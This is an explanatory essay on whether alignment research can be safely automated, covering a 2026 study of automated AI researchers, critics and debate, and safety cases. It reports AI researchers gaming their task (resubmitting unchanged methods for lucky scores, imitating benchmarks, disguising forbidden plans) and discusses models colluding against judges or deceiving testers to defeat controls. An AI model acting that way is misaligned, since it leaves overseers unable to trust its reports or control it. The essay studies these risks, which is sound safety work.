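Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check through experiments, formal methods or both. The rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research", depends much more on judgment. He proposes doing a huge amount of the more easily checked work and using the results to help automate the conceptual research safely.

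A company can test a tool for detecting hidden goals by training some models to have such goals and counting how many the tool finds. But people must rely mostly on judgment to decide whether the tool would also work on a future model that understands it and tries to defeat it. Carlsmith's proposal would help if the experiments produce tools that make such judgments more reliable. Treating success on what can be measured as evidence that the rest is equally sound would be dangerous.

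A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the further worry that making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than making it safe, however hard people work on safety. Companies can measure progress in capability by objective results such as revenue, and they can recover from a failed attempt and try again. But they can evaluate alignment only through human judgment, which may be wrong.

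### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested what automated researchers could do when benchmarks were available. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). For each failure, five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing their results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

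The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would close half the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the scores on three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero. An AI therefore couldn't get a good score by improving only the easy benchmarks.

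They also guarded against several ways in which a high score could mislead.

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the AI researchers | Methods that suit only the known benchmarks | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures |
| Petri, a tool that simulates situations meant to provoke bad behavior | Models that behave well only on benchmark questions | Behavior improved for almost every failure and length of conversation |
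| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Methods that work only on the original small model | The improvement carried over |
| Tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | Safety that comes from making the model less capable | The chosen methods largely preserved these abilities |

Before seeing any result, each AI researcher had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change later. Other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Chen and colleagues could measure how the trained model behaved, so they did not have to trust the AI's explanation of why a method worked.

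Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea for every failure, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI researchers did so many times. The AI's winning score was also the highest of roughly 150, and the highest of many scores tends to be partly luck. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average. They acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

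They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In some others, it made training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating they detected, and the same model did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so a trick that seemed acceptable to one copy might have seemed acceptable to another.

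The study's last experiment comes closest to the company's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence than one from a test it had not optimized for.

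The study also weakens an old reason for thinking such researchers would be easy to contain. In 2022, Leike expected that an automated alignment researcher could work without internet access, persistent memory or much ability to act on its own. The AI researchers in the main experiments searched the web, kept a memory file and ran their own experiments for up to two days. Removing internet access in one run made no detectable difference, so a company could probably impose at least that restriction.

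All ten failures are easier than the company's problem because researchers already knew about them and could provoke them with little effort. Chen and colleagues point out that an AI has nothing to optimize against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes hundreds of half-hour trials useless. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their results are good evidence that AI can find methods for reducing sycophancy in a small model, but much weaker evidence about a model that can recognize and evade its tests.

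### Critics and debate

When no benchmark can settle a question, people have to judge arguments, and other AI systems may be able to help them. One such system is a critic, an AI that looks for flaws in a piece of work. Finding a bug in a long program may take days, but confirming one that a critic has pointed out may take minutes. Leike reports that a critic model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. If people found 40% of the flaws alone, for example, they would find 60% with the critic's help and still miss the rest.

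In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured version called debate. Two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns arguing, each trying to expose the other's mistakes. A person who may know much less than either system then picks a winner, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose one AI says that a list of 1,024 expenses adds up to $48,210 and a second AI disagrees. A judge doesn't have time to add up the list, so the second AI asks the first for the totals of the top and bottom halves. If the overall total is wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too. The second AI picks a half with a wrong total and asks the first to split it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single expense, which the judge can look up.

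In theory, a judge with little computing power can use debate to settle the same large class of questions as an interactive proof. This result assumes that both debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge decides the final small point correctly. Those assumptions are reasonable for a question about expenses, but for a claim such as "this training method will keep a superintelligence honest", the argument may never reach a point the judge can look up.

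In a debate, the honest debater must also be able to find the mistake. A dishonest AI might give an argument with a thousand plausible steps, knowing that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If the honest debater can't find the bad step either, the judge has only an unsupported objection to weigh against a detailed argument.

Debate also requires the two systems to remain opponents. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could cooperate against the people judging them. For example, an AI designer could hide something in its design that benefits both itself and the AI checking it, so that the checker approves the design. He thinks such cooperation requires systems that can reason reliably about each other's commitments, so the objection applies less to using today's models as critics.

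Experiments show that debate can help, at least when the judge lacks information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions. Compared with judging without any help, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges.

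These gains are substantial, but a company would need much greater accuracy before making an irreversible decision. Suppose a debate leads judges to accept 84% of sound safety methods and 16% of unsound ones. If a method had a 10% chance of being sound beforehand, a favorable verdict would raise that to only 37%.

The experiments also made the judges weaker mainly by hiding a text from them, so a debater could often settle a point by quoting the right passage. A judge assessing an AI's safety method may have every relevant document and still not understand the argument. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a range of tasks, including some with no hidden text, such as mathematics. On those, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The AI models in these experiments are now old, and all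 the questions, including those argued by human debaters, had known answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes building prototypes of such schemes next to see how well they work, since nobody really knows.

### The case for going ahead

The company has to combine its benchmarks, expert opinions and debates into a decision. Safety-critical industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Because development includes training, a company could need a safety case before it starts a training run.

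A safety case for the AI's method might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The method reduces deception in current models | Hidden benchmarks and audits | Whether the tests cover the kinds of deception that matter |
| The tests would detect deception if it were there | Models that the company has secretly trained to deceive | Whether a more capable model would deceive in the same way |
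| The method will still work on the successor | Results from a series of increasingly capable models | Whether something changes beyond the last model tested |
| The company can stop the successor if the method fails | Exercises in which people try to defeat the controls | Whether the successor could find a way that people missed |

If each claim had a 95% chance of being true and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%. The company would not need all four to be true if it could still stop the successor when the safety method failed. But both protections could fail together, because a successor that deceives its testers could also hide a plan to defeat the controls.

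The safety case is useful because it shows where the company is relying on the AI's word. If the only reason to expect the method to work on the successor is a theoretical argument from the AI, hundreds of good benchmark results for current models would not strengthen that argument. The company should ask reviewers who gain nothing from the launch to look for flaws in the argument, and should discount it heavily if they can't explain it without the AI's help.

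An AI could also write the entire safety case, which would increase the risk if its mistakes in the method and in the argument had the same cause. The company can reduce this risk by deciding what evidence it needs before it sees the AI's proposal. Its own staff can then implement the method and test it on models with planted faults that the AI doesn't know about. These precautions work best against faults that already appear in current models.

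The company can also make the first use easier to reverse by giving the successor limited tasks whose effects people can check and undo. If the method fails under these conditions, it may do little damage, and the company learns something from the failure. But if the successor behaves well, that may be because it has no opportunity to gain from behaving badly. Removing the restrictions later would be another first use, and the company would need a new safety case.
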